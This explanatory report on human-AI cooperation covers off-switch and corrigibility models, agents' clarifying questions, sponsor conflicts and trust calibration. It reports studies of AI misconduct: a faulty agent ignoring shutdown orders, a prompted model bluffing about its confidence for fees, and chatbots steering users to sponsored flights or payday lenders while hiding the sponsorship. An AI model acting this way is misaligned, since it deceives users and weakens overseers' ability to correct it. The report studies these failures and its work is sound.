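Suppose the agent gives the action a 70% chance of being worth 10 and a 30% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 4 on average. If the person always decides correctly, waiting is worth 7 on average, because the person stops the bad action and allows the good one. The agent therefore has no reason to disable its off switch, however confident it is, as long as it thinks it could be wrong.

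A person who makes mistakes weakens this incentive. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, and the agent thinks the action is good with probability $p$ of at least one half, waiting is worth $10p - 10e$ and acting is worth $20p - 10$. Waiting is better only if

$$e < 1 - p$$

The agent should defer if the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. As an example of when it shouldn't, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. But an agent that is wrongly sure of itself may treat a competent adult the same way. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also warns that an agent has less incentive to defer when it is too certain of what a person wants and knows that the person is irrational.

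### What if the person is wrong about what they want?

The assistance game assumes that the person knows θ and acts on it reasonably well, but people give careless orders and often don't know what they want until they see it.

Milli and colleagues reply that an agent can treat an order as evidence without always obeying it. They model a person who usually chooses well but sometimes errs, giving each order with probability proportional to $e^{Q(a;\theta)/\beta}$, where $Q$ is the order's value and β measures how error-prone the person is. They prove that an agent with a correct model of this person does better on average by acting on its best estimate of θ than by always obeying. An agent acting on that estimate obeys every order only if the person never errs. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018)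 also relaxed the assumption that the person is rational, using a faster way of solving the game.

These replies deal with occasional slips better than with persistent mistakes. If a traveller always books the cheapest flight and always regrets it, the agent will conclude that they prefer cheap flights. The game also keeps θ fixed, so it cannot represent a person who discovers what they want along the way.

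### What if the agent's model is wrong?

An agent can misjudge a person's goals, even when the person behaves sensibly, if it misunderstands how they make decisions. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) concludes that inferring goals from behaviour is highly sensitive to many plausible errors of this kind, and that no realistic model of people will be free of them.

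*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how an error can also remove the agent's reason to accept correction. In its example, a safe action is worth 1, and a risky one is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on θ. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has got a sign wrong, in which case the agent calculates the −50 as +54. A faulty agent takes the risky action whatever the person says, and ignores an order to shut down. In 5% of all cases, the agent is faulty and θ has its bad value, which leads to an average loss of 2.5. The person has no policy that can make up for this loss, because the best possible outcome is worth only 2.

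If the programmers hard-code the agent to obey shutdown orders, the person can ask for the safe action and switch off an agent that disobeys. This arrangement is worth 0.9 on average, but only if the agent can't avoid situations where the person can give the order. Carey therefore argues that shutdown should depend on something simple, such as one small verified module, rather than on the agent having the right beliefs about everything.

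Milli and colleagues suggest designing agents to err towards obedience. In their simulations, an agent whose model left out features the person cared about obeyed too little, while one whose model included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more. They therefore recommend including more features. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove Carey's problem, because the larger model can still contain a sign error.

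Even when an agent has a correct model, calculating how to act is hard. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* presents methods that, over many rounds, approach a fraction 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the reward of the best possible pair of policies. It also proves that guaranteeing a larger fraction is computationally intractable.

### AssistanceZero and its tests with people

Laidlaw and colleagues had more success once they separated working out the plan from deciding what to build. Their method, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. A neural network suggests moves and estimates how well the game is going, as in AlphaZero, but it also predicts which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next. The assistant uses these predictions to simulate possible moves. It estimates the reward for each by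 averaging over the plans it considers possible:

$$\hat{R} = \sum_{\theta \in \Theta} R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)\, \hat{p}(\theta \mid h')$$

where $h'$ is the history of the game including the simulated moves. With the same simulated person for whom the first assistant had built almost nothing, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house and reduced the person's placing and breaking of blocks from 200 actions to 158.

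An agent's model of the person may be wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues also compared eight such models. After ten minutes of building alone, real people had finished 80% of a house. A model trained purely for reward had finished 99%, and one that imitated recordings of people had finished 41%. A model that combined imitation with planning had finished 75%, and they used it to train the final assistant. Its recordings came from just 18 games by five people.

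In the human study, 16 participants each built the same house five times. After a practice build, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an experienced Minecraft player, in varying order. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone (p < .05, one-sided). They rated its helpfulness 3.1 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human expert. They were impressed that it learned from corrections, for example by removing several wrong blocks after they had broken one or two.

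This is good evidence that an agent can help real people without being told the goal, though it comes from a small study of a single task. It is weak evidence about people who are unsure what they want, because every participant had the blueprint on the screen. The assistant also could not ask questions and could only watch what the person did.

### Do language-model agents ask?

Language models can ask users what they mean, but often don't when they should. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models can recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, yet rarely ask for clarification when they have to answer it. Giving them retrieved documents made their answers more accurate but also made them less likely to ask for clarification, whether or not the question was ambiguous.

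More reasoning doesn't solve the problem of models failing to check what a user meant. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested models on ambiguous questions from a set of 2,000. When they prompted GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, to reason before acting, it asked very few clarifying questions at any setting above low reasoning effort. Other models showed similar trends. The researchers suggest that the models used the extra reasoning to compose a better answer instead of checking what the user meant.

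Telling a model to ask clarifying questions isn't enough. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that prompted models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They propose training with separate rewards for knowing when to ask and for asking useful questions.

In the simulated kitchen, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of users' hidden preferences when it had examples of other users' preferences. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many as REVOIR. REVOIR also beat an agent that always asked by about 6 points. Without the examples, it only matched that agent, but it asked one eleventh as many questions. REVOIR was the only method in its comparison that asked less and relied on corrections when users could easily correct an answer to an ambiguous question, as in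 the example of the exchangeable ticket.

Good questions matter in programming too. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a model trained to ask about things that affect the task and that the user can answer. The model matched GPT-5's performance of 36.80% on incomplete software requests while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

*AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that receiving the information they asked for would raise agents' success rate by an average of 15.3 percentage points when the goal was unclear. The gain would be 17.4 points larger when part of the goal was missing than when it was ambiguous. Clarification would do little to stop agents from breaking constraints. These estimates do not come from agents that actually received answers.

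The other results are also limited because REVOIR and the programming model both got their answers from language models playing the user. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues checked their simulated user, human annotators agreed with its decisions to accept or reject an answer in 72 of 89 cases. A simulated user doesn't get tired of questions, so the researchers choose how heavily to penalize asking them.

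An agent can also state its assumption and go ahead. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) classifies this separately from asking and from not noticing the problem. If the agent says "I've assumed you want the cheap fare", the user can read that in a few seconds and object, which is useful as long as the ticket can be exchanged.

*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) compared people with language models on a building task and found that people rarely asked about ambiguous wording directly. They often left it unresolved, and some said they thought they had finished and were ready for the next instruction or a correction. A language model given an unclear reference to "the previous one" asked which of two things the phrase referred to. Either approach works with toy blocks, because a misplaced block is easy to move.

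## What happens when the agent also serves someone else's interests?

An agent that gains from its user's decision has a reason to influence that decision, even if one of its goals is for the user to do well. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. It can arise whenever one person, the principal, relies on an agent who knows more, works unobserved and has a separate source of reward.

Software that books flights may find a cheaper fare and not show it to the traveller, which is a problem of hidden information. It may also search only three airlines while appearing to search them all, which is a problem of hidden action. If the software gained only when the traveller did, it would have no reason to use either advantage against her. A commission from an airline creates a reason, because the software's payment then depends on something other than her welfare. The assistance game rules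 out this conflict by giving the person and the agent the same reward.

An agent may also serve parties whose interests conflict with its user's. Its developer wants people to keep using it and, if it carries advertising, to notice the ads. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of a platform that sells subscriptions and shows ads, gives the example of a sponsored comparison that favours a product less suited to the user. A travel site that deploys the agent may want to sell whatever earns it most, and a merchant may pay for recommendations. An employer may provide the assistant that its staff consult about their unpaid overtime. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) suggests that a chatbot's political answers could favour a party that has paid, or the views of the company's owners.

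### How a small fee distorts advice

Suppose an agent values a correct result at 10 and earns a fee $f$ whenever the user delegates the task. The user alone is right 70% of the time and the agent 60%. If the agent gives honest advice, she does the task herself and the agent gets 0.7 × 10 = 7. If it claims to be right 80% of the time and she believes it, she delegates and the agent gets 0.6 × 10 + $f$ = 6 + $f$. The agent therefore gains by overstating its accuracy whenever the fee is above 1, even though both want the right answer.

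More generally, if the agent values a correct result at $V$, and the user and the agent succeed with probabilities $p_U$ and $p_A$, overstatement pays when

$$f > V\,(p_U - p_A)$$

An agent that was right only 20% of the time would need a fee above 5 to gain from overstating its ability. The incentive to overstate is therefore strongest when the agent is only slightly worse than the user, which is also when she is least likely to notice. An agent that gave no weight to the result would overstate its ability for any fee.

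The example has only one round. If the user has more tasks later, she may stop using an agent that fails too often, and this risk could keep the agent honest.

### The Confidence Game

Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, studied how far concern for its reputation restrains such an agent. In their game, a user faces a series of tasks, each worth 1 to her when finished. She can do a task herself, which always works but takes effort worth 0.50, or pay the agent 0.10 to try. The agent first reports its chance of success, which is 85% on an easy task and 15% on a hard one. Delegating is worth 0.75 to her on an easy task and 0.05 on a hard one, against 0.50 if she does it herself, so she would delegate only the easy tasks if she could tell them apart. But the agent earns its fee whenever she delegates, even if it fails.

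The user doesn't know how capable the agent is or whether it is honest. A more capable agent finds 80% of tasks easy, and a less capable one finds 20% easy. Honest agents report their true chance of success, while strategic ones report whatever earns the most fees. The user revises her opinion of the agent after each round, but she sees how it performs only if she delegates. An agent can therefore avoid a visible failure by reporting low confidence and letting her do the task herself.

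Arghal and colleagues analysed two rounds of this game and proved that, under their assumptions, honest reporting by every agent is not an equilibrium. If the user believed every report, she would blame bad luck when an agent failed after a confident report. A strategic agent could then bluff on hard tasks without hurting its reputation.

How often it should bluff depends on how much it cares about the present. Let $\delta$ be the weight it gives to this round's fee $c$, and $1-\delta$ the weight on the next one. If a single failure would cost it the user's trust, a bluff on a hard task gains $\delta c$ now and has an 85% chance of losing the next fee. Bluffing every time pays when

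$$\delta c > 0.85\,(1-\delta)\,c, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta > 0.46$$

Below that value, an agent should in theory bluff on only some hard tasks. An agent whose reputation would survive a failure should bluff on all hard tasks, whatever the value of $\delta$.

To compare a real system with this theory, Arghal and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, play the agent. They told the model its true chance of success on each task, so any false report had to come from the incentives, not from misjudging its ability. They created 100 situations by varying the user's beliefs about the agent and the value of $\delta$. In each situation, they asked the model for 20 reports on an easy task and 20 on a hard one.

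The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks and 98% of the easy ones. The table compares its bluffing rate on hard tasks with the rate under the theoretical strategy.

| Agent's reputation | | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.25 | δ = 0.45 | δ = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would survive a failure | Model | 55% | 64% | 58% | 75% |
| | Theory | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Would not survive a failure | Model | 57% | 59% | 53% | 69% |
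| | Theory (average) | 57% | 57% | 57% | 100% |

The model bluffed more once $\delta$ passed the threshold, as the theory predicts for an agent with a fragile reputation, but it did the same when its reputation was safe and the threshold shouldn't have mattered. It seems to have bluffed less than the theory predicts because it underestimated how well bluffing would work. The model had to forecast its earnings from each report, and when those forecasts favoured one report, it chose that report 95% of the time. When the user was certain to delegate after a confident report, it estimated the chance at 68% on average. When the next fee was guaranteed, it forecast receiving only 44% of it.

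In a second experiment, the model answered multiple-choice mathematics questions and had to judge its own chances of being right. Outside the game, it reported an average confidence of 82% and got 73% right. In the game, its confidence rose to 86% and its accuracy fell to 67%, a drop Arghal and colleagues couldn't explain. Its reported confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Outside the game, the model was on average 29 percentage points more confident when it was right than when it was wrong, but in the game this gap shrank to 14 points.

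### What the user lost

When a bluff succeeds, the agent gains 0.10 and the user loses 0.45, because she gets 0.05 from a task that would have brought her 0.50. Arghal and colleagues calculated that a user who believed the reports would lose 68% of what she could have gained by delegating to an honest agent.

Across all the situations, 71% of this loss would remain even if she knew exactly how often the agent bluffed. Suppose a less able agent, for whom only 20% of tasks are easy, bluffs at the measured rate. It reports high confidence on nearly all the easy tasks and on 56% of the hard ones, which are four times as numerous. Only about 36% of the tasks it reports high confidence on would succeed, and she needs 60% for delegation to be worthwhile. Her best response is to ignore the reports and do everything herself, which means losing the agent's help on the easy tasks too.

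Greater ability reduces the harm without removing it. If every agent were strategic and fewer than 64% were able, a trusting user would be worse off than with no agent. Even if all of them were able, she would lose 36% of the potential gains.

These figures come from an agent instructed to pursue fees. Its prompt described it as "STRATEGIC", instructed it to maximise its total payoff, and stated that a strategic agent's reports need not be true. The experiment therefore shows that the model will misreport its confidence when given that role, but does not show that it would do so in ordinary use. The results also depended on the prompt's wording, with other versions producing bluffing rates as high as 86%. The user in every test was a calculation, so the losses are estimates for an ideally rational person, and the measurements cover only one model.

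### Chatbots that have sponsors

Advertising is a more familiar source of the same conflict. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 language models as assistants on a flight-booking site. Each model's system prompt, which the site writes and the user doesn't see, suggested favouring sponsoring airlines but didn't require it. When the user asked for a flight in the basic test, the model could recommend a sponsored one or one that cost little more than half as much.

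Other tests covered further conflicts that Wu and colleagues had derived from the norms of cooperative conversation and from US advertising rules.

| Situation | What would serve the sponsor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for a recommendation | Recommending the expensive flight | 18 of 23 models did so more than half the time |
| The user asks to book a particular flight | Bringing up the sponsored one | Every model did so at least sometimes, and Grok 4.1 Fast always did |
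| The model brings up the sponsored flight | Not mentioning the sponsorship | 65% of the time on average |
| The model brings up the sponsored flight | Not mentioning its price | 21% of the time on average |
| The user needs help with a maths problem | Advertising a study service as well | All models solved the problem, but most also advertised |
| The user is in financial trouble | Suggesting a sponsored payday lender | At least 60% of the time, except for Claude 4.5 Opus (0–1%) |

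In the basic test, Grok 4.1 Fast chose the sponsored flight 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. No model was best on every measure. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never suggested a payday lender, but when it mentioned a sponsored flight, it nearly always failed to say that the flight was sponsored. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights themselves, so a check for factual errors would have missed the problem.

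On average, the models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to users whose messages suggested a privileged background (64% of the time) than to disadvantaged users (49%). One possible justification is that wealthy travellers will hardly notice the extra cost, but they still get nothing for it.

The conflict here differs from the one in the Confidence Game, because the model was reconciling the wishes of two parties, and nobody paid it or told it to maximise revenue. How much the site would earn had little effect on its recommendations. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Raising the site's commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by about 80 points.

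### A request that removes the effect

Maier and colleagues repeated the tests on two OpenAI models that Wu and colleagues had also used and on ten open-weight models. The main finding held up, with the OpenAI models recommending the sponsored flight 53.0% of the time and the open-weight models 46.9%.

The researchers then added a request of at most thirty tokens (words or parts of words) to the user's message, asking the assistant to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell to 1.0% for the open-weight models and to zero for the two OpenAI models.

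The title credits the table, but the request also included a rule for choosing. Another request, which asked for the cheapest acceptable flight but no table, lowered the rates to 2.4% and 6.5%, so most of the improvement may come from stating a clear rule. That is easy if the user wants the lowest price, but someone who wants a good balance of price, comfort and arrival time can't reduce the choice to one short rule. Neither study tested such a request.

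Payday loans were the exception to this encouraging result. The open-weight models promoted a lender to a user in financial distress in 958 of 1,000 trials, and the OpenAI models did so in all 200. Maier and colleagues didn't try the table request for these loans. They argue that it wouldn't help, because somebody in distress is in no position to compare offers, and a table of payday lenders would still lead to a payday loan. They counted promotions by searching for phrases such as "payday loan", which would also pick up a warning against one. After checking 30 replies, they estimated that this inflated the count by less than 2%, but that sample is too small to establish such a low error. The rate would still be very high if the overcount were modest.

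The exact rates in both studies also depend on which language model classified the replies. Maier and colleagues had three models classify the same 1,000 replies, and the resulting shares of sponsored recommendations were 47%, 65% and 71%. The table request had a large effect whichever model they used.

### Do real products behave this way?

According to Maier and colleagues, Google extended ads to the AI summaries in its desktop search in May 2025, and OpenAI began a trial of ads in ChatGPT in January 2026. In both studies, the researchers sent invented flights and their own instructions directly to the models, so neither study tested these services.

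The results are most relevant to a company that builds a shopping or travel assistant on someone else's model and tells it to favour certain products. They show that many models would follow such an instruction, and that their answers need not reveal it. They don't show that any company has given one. A service could instead keep sponsorship information from the model and have a separate program place ads beside its answer. This would prevent the effect that Wu and colleagues measured.

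The tests also measure only what the models recommend, so they don't show how many people would buy the more expensive flight. Developers have since released newer models, and models from the same period differed so much that it is risky to assume the newer ones behave like their predecessors.

### A loyal agent can still help the seller

An agent with no sponsor can also fail to protect its user's interests. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had one AI agent buy headphones from another. Some buying agents received a description of the customer, such as a graduate student or a serious audiophile, but no budget. Others received a maximum budget and strict instructions to keep it secret. A third agent read each conversation and estimated the most the customer would pay.

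| Intended maximum | Estimate when the buyer had a description | Estimate when the buyer had a secret budget |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $88 | $111 |
| $100 | $104 | $155 |
| $150 | $163 | $185 |
| $200 | $260 | $185 |
| $300 | $377 | $211 |
| $500 | $510 | $222 |

The estimate rose by about $100 for every extra $100 in the intended maximum when the agent had a description of the customer, but by only $21 when it had a secret budget. Alavi and Nozari call the cause "role coherence": an agent told to represent a certain kind of person shops as that person would. The student's agent questioned whether a better pair was worth another $40, while the audiophile's agent asked about technical details and didn't object to a price of $400. The estimates still rose by $93 per $100 after the researchers removed everything that identified the customer from the conversations, so a seller could learn what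 the customer would pay from how the agent shopped.

The agent hadn't disobeyed anyone, and what made it useful also made it revealing, so the problem is hard to fix by training agents to be more loyal. Alavi and Nozari go further and conclude that no instruction to the agent can stop the leak. But they didn't test giving the agent a description and telling it to hide its reactions to prices, which is the most obvious instruction to try.

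The experiment doesn't show that customers would pay more, because the seller never used the estimates to set a price. The "maximum" was a figure the researchers assigned to each description, not a real customer's limit. Three descriptions written for the $300 level led to average estimates of $290, $386 and $480. Since Claude Haiku 4.5 played every role, the third agent may also have been unusually good at interpreting a buyer running on the same model.

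### Disclosure

The simplest remedy is to tell users who is paying. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats advertising as deceptive if it misleads people into thinking it is independent. Wu and colleagues warn that a chatbot that hides a sponsorship could break such rules.

*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to make disclosure easier. The model writes its answer without any ads. Advertisers then compete to place ads between the paragraphs, where the service can label them clearly. Because the ads are prepared in advance, the service can check them for false claims. Advertisers bid on broad subjects such as hotels or airlines, so they don't need to see what the user wrote.

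Labels may not make people comfortable with the ads. Xu and colleagues surveyed 48 people, and 65% found ads in chatbot answers unacceptable, while 4% found them acceptable. Hidden influence was a common worry, which labelling would address. The sample is too small to support firm conclusions about users in general.

The main objection to disclosure is that a user who knows about a conflict still doesn't know what unbiased advice would have been. In the Confidence Game, a user who knew exactly how the agent misreported could recover only 29% of her loss. A "sponsored" label gives her far less information. Separating the ads from the answer protects users better, as long as the company doesn't also shape the answer to make the advertising space more valuable.

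### Duties of loyalty

Lawyers must put their clients' interests ahead of their own, and they generally can't act for both sides of a dispute. Some brokers have similar obligations. A law could place the same duty on companies that offer AI agents, so that a travel assistant would have to recommend the flight that suits the traveller, whatever the airlines pay. Such a law would go further than a disclosure rule, because disclosing a conflict wouldn't release the company from its duty.

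A breach is hard to prove because one conversation seldom shows whether a recommendation for an expensive flight was disloyal, mistaken or sensible. Investigators could run the same requests many times with and without the sponsorship, as researchers do, but they would need access to the company's instructions to the agent.

Telling the model to be loyal isn't enough to fulfil such a duty. When Wu and colleagues instructed models to act only in the customer's interest, most recommended fewer sponsored flights, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended more of them, often in over 90% of cases. In the replication, the instruction lowered GPT-4o's rate from 45% to 26%, so it still recommended the wrong flight to about one customer in four. A company would have to test what its agent does, and Wu and colleagues argue that the websites that deploy models should share this responsibility with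 the developers.

### Paying for results

If payment creates the conflict, changing the payment might remove it, but paying the agent only when it succeeds helps less than one might expect. In the earlier example, an agent that overstated its ability would get 6 + 0.6$f$, so it would still gain by overstating whenever the fee $f$ was above about 1.67.

The contract also needs a penalty for failure. Suppose the agent earns 3 for a correct result and pays 7 for a wrong one. An agent that is right 70% of the time, which is the user's own success rate, would break even on these payments. An agent that is right 60% of the time would lose 1 on average, so it would get 5 in total by overstating its ability, compared with 7 for honest advice. An agent that is right 80% of the time would gain 1 on average and get 9 in total, so delegation would be better for both the agent and the user.

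This works only if both sides can tell whether the result is correct. They may be able to check a sum or a delivery, but medical advice or a choice of school is much harder to judge because the results may take years to appear and have many causes. An agent paid for the part that is easy to measure has a reason to neglect the rest. The user also has to know her own success rate to set the penalty, and developers may refuse to accept the penalty. Economists have designed payments that reward forecasters most when they are honest, but Arghal and colleagues note that some of these guarantees fail when the forecaster has a stake in the decision.

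### Agents the user controls

A user could instead pay for an agent that takes no money from anyone else, or run one on her own computer. She would then write its instructions, so no travel site could add a preference for certain airlines. An open-weight model doesn't protect her if the site still writes the instructions. All ten open-weight models that Maier and colleagues tested favoured sponsors at least some of the time when the site's instructions suggested it.

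The main objection is cost, because people who can't afford a subscription or a powerful computer would be left with the agents that advertisers pay for. Maier and colleagues expect price-comparison sites to protect users more cheaply, as they did when airfares became confusing. But such sites can have the same conflict of interest. Wu and colleagues cite a 2020 FTC complaint about rankings that looked objective but depended on payment.

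A user who controls the agent also doesn't necessarily control what sellers learn from it or show to it. Alavi and Nozari suggest three ways to stop a seller from inferring a customer's limit from the agent's behaviour: turning the description into a generic request, varying it between sessions, or pooling many buyers so that the seller can't link a conversation to a person. They haven't tested these methods, and each would make the agent's service less personal. Sellers can also try to influence the agent directly. *Ads for Agents* (2026) examines services that deliver advertising through the tools that agents connect to, where the user may never see it.

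## When do people trust an agent, and when are they right to?

People are right to trust an agent when it does better than they would without it. In experiments, they often base their trust on other things, such as whether they understand the agent's moves or how well it did at an unrelated task. Even well-founded trust doesn't guarantee cooperation, because some people who expect an agent to cooperate take advantage of it.

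### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help with a person's goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could be harmed. This definition comes from the automation researchers Lee and See, and Siu, Peña and colleagues use it in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021). Reliance is behaviour, such as taking the agent's advice or leaving its work unchanged. Trustworthiness is how much trust the agent deserves, given how well it does the job and whose interests it serves.

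Trusting software is different from relying on it. An accountant may trust her software but still redo its sums because she has to sign the accounts, while a driver may follow a navigation app he distrusts because he has no map. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) notes that most researchers therefore measure trust by asking people and reliance by watching what they do.

People who trust an agent more than it deserves (overtrust) tend to use it even when it is wrong or does worse than they would (over-reliance). People who trust it less than it deserves (undertrust) tend not to use it even when it would do better (under-reliance).

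People who trust an agent more also say they want it to do more of the work. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) found this in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, a survey of 289 US adults who each judged nine everyday tasks. The tasks were imagined, so the answers measure willingness to rely on an agent rather than actual reliance.

Whether an agent deserves reliance can depend on how it is used. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that repairs a fault in a program. A developer who reads the repair before accepting it can catch a bad one. If the agent installs the repair unreviewed, a subtle error may go unnoticed until the program fails, so she needs stronger evidence beforehand that the agent is reliable. She needs even stronger evidence if agents build on one another's work. Suppose five agents work in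 a chain, each does sound work 95% of the time, and any error spoils the result. If their errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the final result is sound only about 77% of the time.

### One hundred cases

Suppose a person and an agent can each decide the same 100 insurance claims, of which 60 are routine and 40 unusual.

| Claims | Agent right | Person right |
|---|---|---|
| 60 routine | 57 | 42 |
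| 40 unusual | 20 | 28 |
| All 100 | 77 | 70 |

If the person always relies on the agent, 77 decisions are right, and if she never does, 70 are. If she relies on it only for routine claims, 57 + 28 = 85 are right. Compared with this, over-reliance on the unusual claims results in 8 fewer correct decisions, and under-reliance on the routine ones results in 15 fewer.

Doing the easy work oneself and handing over whatever looks difficult gives 42 + 20 = 62 here, which is worse than not having the agent. Many people would be tempted to divide the work this way.

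In general, let $n_k$ be the number of cases of type $k$, $a_k$ and $h_k$ the agent's and the person's chances of being right on them, and $r_k$ the share in which the person relies on the agent. The expected number of correct decisions is

$$\sum_k n_k \left[ r_k a_k + (1 - r_k)\, h_k \right]$$

For each type, the best $r_k$ is 1 if the agent is better and 0 if the person is. Relying on the agent in only some cases of a type doesn't help unless the choice depends on a difference between those cases. For example, if someone knows that the agent is right 77% of the time and relies on it for a random 77% of claims, she gets about 75% right, compared with 77% if she always relied on it.

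Her trust could therefore match the agent's average accuracy perfectly, and she still might not reach 85. Siu and colleagues call a match between trust and the agent's capabilities "calibration", and use "resolution" for whether people trust the agent across the right range of situations. In this report, calibrated trust requires both.

She also has to recognise which claims are routine. If she mistakes a fraction $m$ of each type for the other, and her mistakes have nothing to do with who would have been right, she gets

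$$85 - 15m - 8m = 85 - 23m$$

This beats always relying on the agent only when $m$ is below 8/23, or about 35%. A person who can't sort the claims better than that should let the agent decide them all.

Knowing when the agent fails doesn't help if the person fails on the same cases. If she also got only 20 of the unusual claims right, taking them back from the agent would leave the total at 77. He and his colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which calibrating trust wasn't enough to improve decisions, and they conclude that people and agents also need complementary strengths.

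### Players who disliked a partner that scored as well

Siu and colleagues used the card game Hanabi to test whether people prefer a partner trained to work with strangers. Each of 29 adults played three games with SmartBot, a program with hand-written rules, and three with an agent trained using Other-Play, the method that shuffles labels to discourage private codes. The participants didn't know which partner they had, and the order varied.

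The researchers recorded the scores and, after each game, asked participants to rate twelve statements such as "I understand the agent's intentions". Participants also filled in a workload questionnaire after each set of three games. At the end, they answered eight questions comparing the two partners, including which they preferred, trusted and understood more.

Scores did not differ significantly between the partners (p = .709), but participants favoured SmartBot on seven of the eight questions. Opinion was split on the eighth, mental workload. According to Siu and colleagues, a low workload with the learned agent often meant that a frustrated player had given up on teamwork. One player complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

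After each game, participants rated the statement "I do not trust the agent", and their ratings did not differ significantly between the partners. But when they had to say which partner they trusted more, they chose SmartBot. Trust questionnaires with different wording may therefore produce different results for the same agent.

The 19 participants who considered themselves experienced at Hanabi rated the learned agent much lower than the ten novices did, but the two groups gave SmartBot similar ratings. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts decide quickly by recognising familiar situations, and that an unpredictable partner makes this knowledge useless. If they are right, the people best placed to judge an agent's work may also be the hardest to win over.

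Some players seem to have preferred the partner that helped them less. Three participants reached 24 of 25 points in a game with the learned agent, yet all three gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference rating. Their totals over three games were 57, 68 and 70 with the learned agent, compared with 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot. But luck plays a large part in so few games, particularly as the decks weren't matched. The lack of a significant difference among 29 people also doesn't prove that the two partners were equally good.

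A larger study supports part of this result. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) reports an experiment with 241 people. A team's final score predicted their preferences less well than measures such as how varied the agent's actions were and how well it worked with other agents. So a high score is a poor guide to whether people will like a partner, but this doesn't mean they will always prefer agents that follow hand-written rules to agents that learn.

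The two approaches can also be combined. In *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates*, Kantack (2021) consulted human players to choose twelve things for his agent, Cyclone, to consider, such as whether a card is safe to discard or whether a hint singles out one card. A program then learned how much weight to give each one, first by imitating 376 of Kantack's own decisions and then by playing with that imitation. Cyclone averaged 16.5 points with 21 people it had never played with and won a contest at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. The contest ranked agents by score, so Cyclone's win isn't evidence that people liked playing with it. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) gives researchers better tools for measuring this by developing questionnaires on how cooperative a partner seems.

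### Beliefs that carry over between tasks

In the 100-case example, a person has to estimate the agent's ability separately for each type of case. People find this hard, according to *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026). In the study, 240 people used a simulated assistant that was scripted to be right 30% of the time when spotting grammatical errors, 60% when planning a day's travel and 90% when answering questions about pictures. The order of the tasks varied between participants.

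Each task had ten rounds. In each round, participants either answered themselves or let the assistant answer. They then saw the correct answer and the assistant's answer, and estimated the chance that the assistant would be right next time.

Participants carried part of their estimate over from one task to the next. Those whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next 3 to 4 points higher. Within a task, people revised their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as much as they should have.

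Biswas and colleagues set that standard with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. In round $t$, the ideal change in belief is

$$\Delta b_t = \frac{f_t - m_{t-1}}{n_0 + t}$$

Here $f_t$ is 1 if the assistant was right and 0 if it was wrong, $m_{t-1}$ is the ideal belief before the round, and $n_0$ measures how firmly the person held her first estimate. Suppose she starts at 50% and holds this belief as firmly as if she had already seen four answers. After one correct answer, her estimate should rise by 0.5/5, to 60%. If she updates at half the ideal rate, it rises to 55%.

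| Right answers in ten rounds | Ideal belief afterwards | Belief at half the ideal rate |
|---|---|---|
| 9 (pictures) | 79% | 64% |
| 3 (grammar) | 36% | 43% |

In this illustration, people who update slowly trust the good assistant too little and the bad one too much. The half-rate beliefs differ by 21 points, so the person coming from the picture questions would start a new task with about 6 to 9 points more trust than the person coming from the grammar task.

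Biswas and colleagues regard any carry-over of trust between unrelated tasks as irrational. That is a little strict, because a participant who knows only that one system does both tasks might reasonably treat success at one as weak evidence about the other. In this experiment, though, that evidence was misleading. Participants impressed by the assistant's picture answers had to unlearn their trust on the grammar task, where it was wrong seven times in ten.

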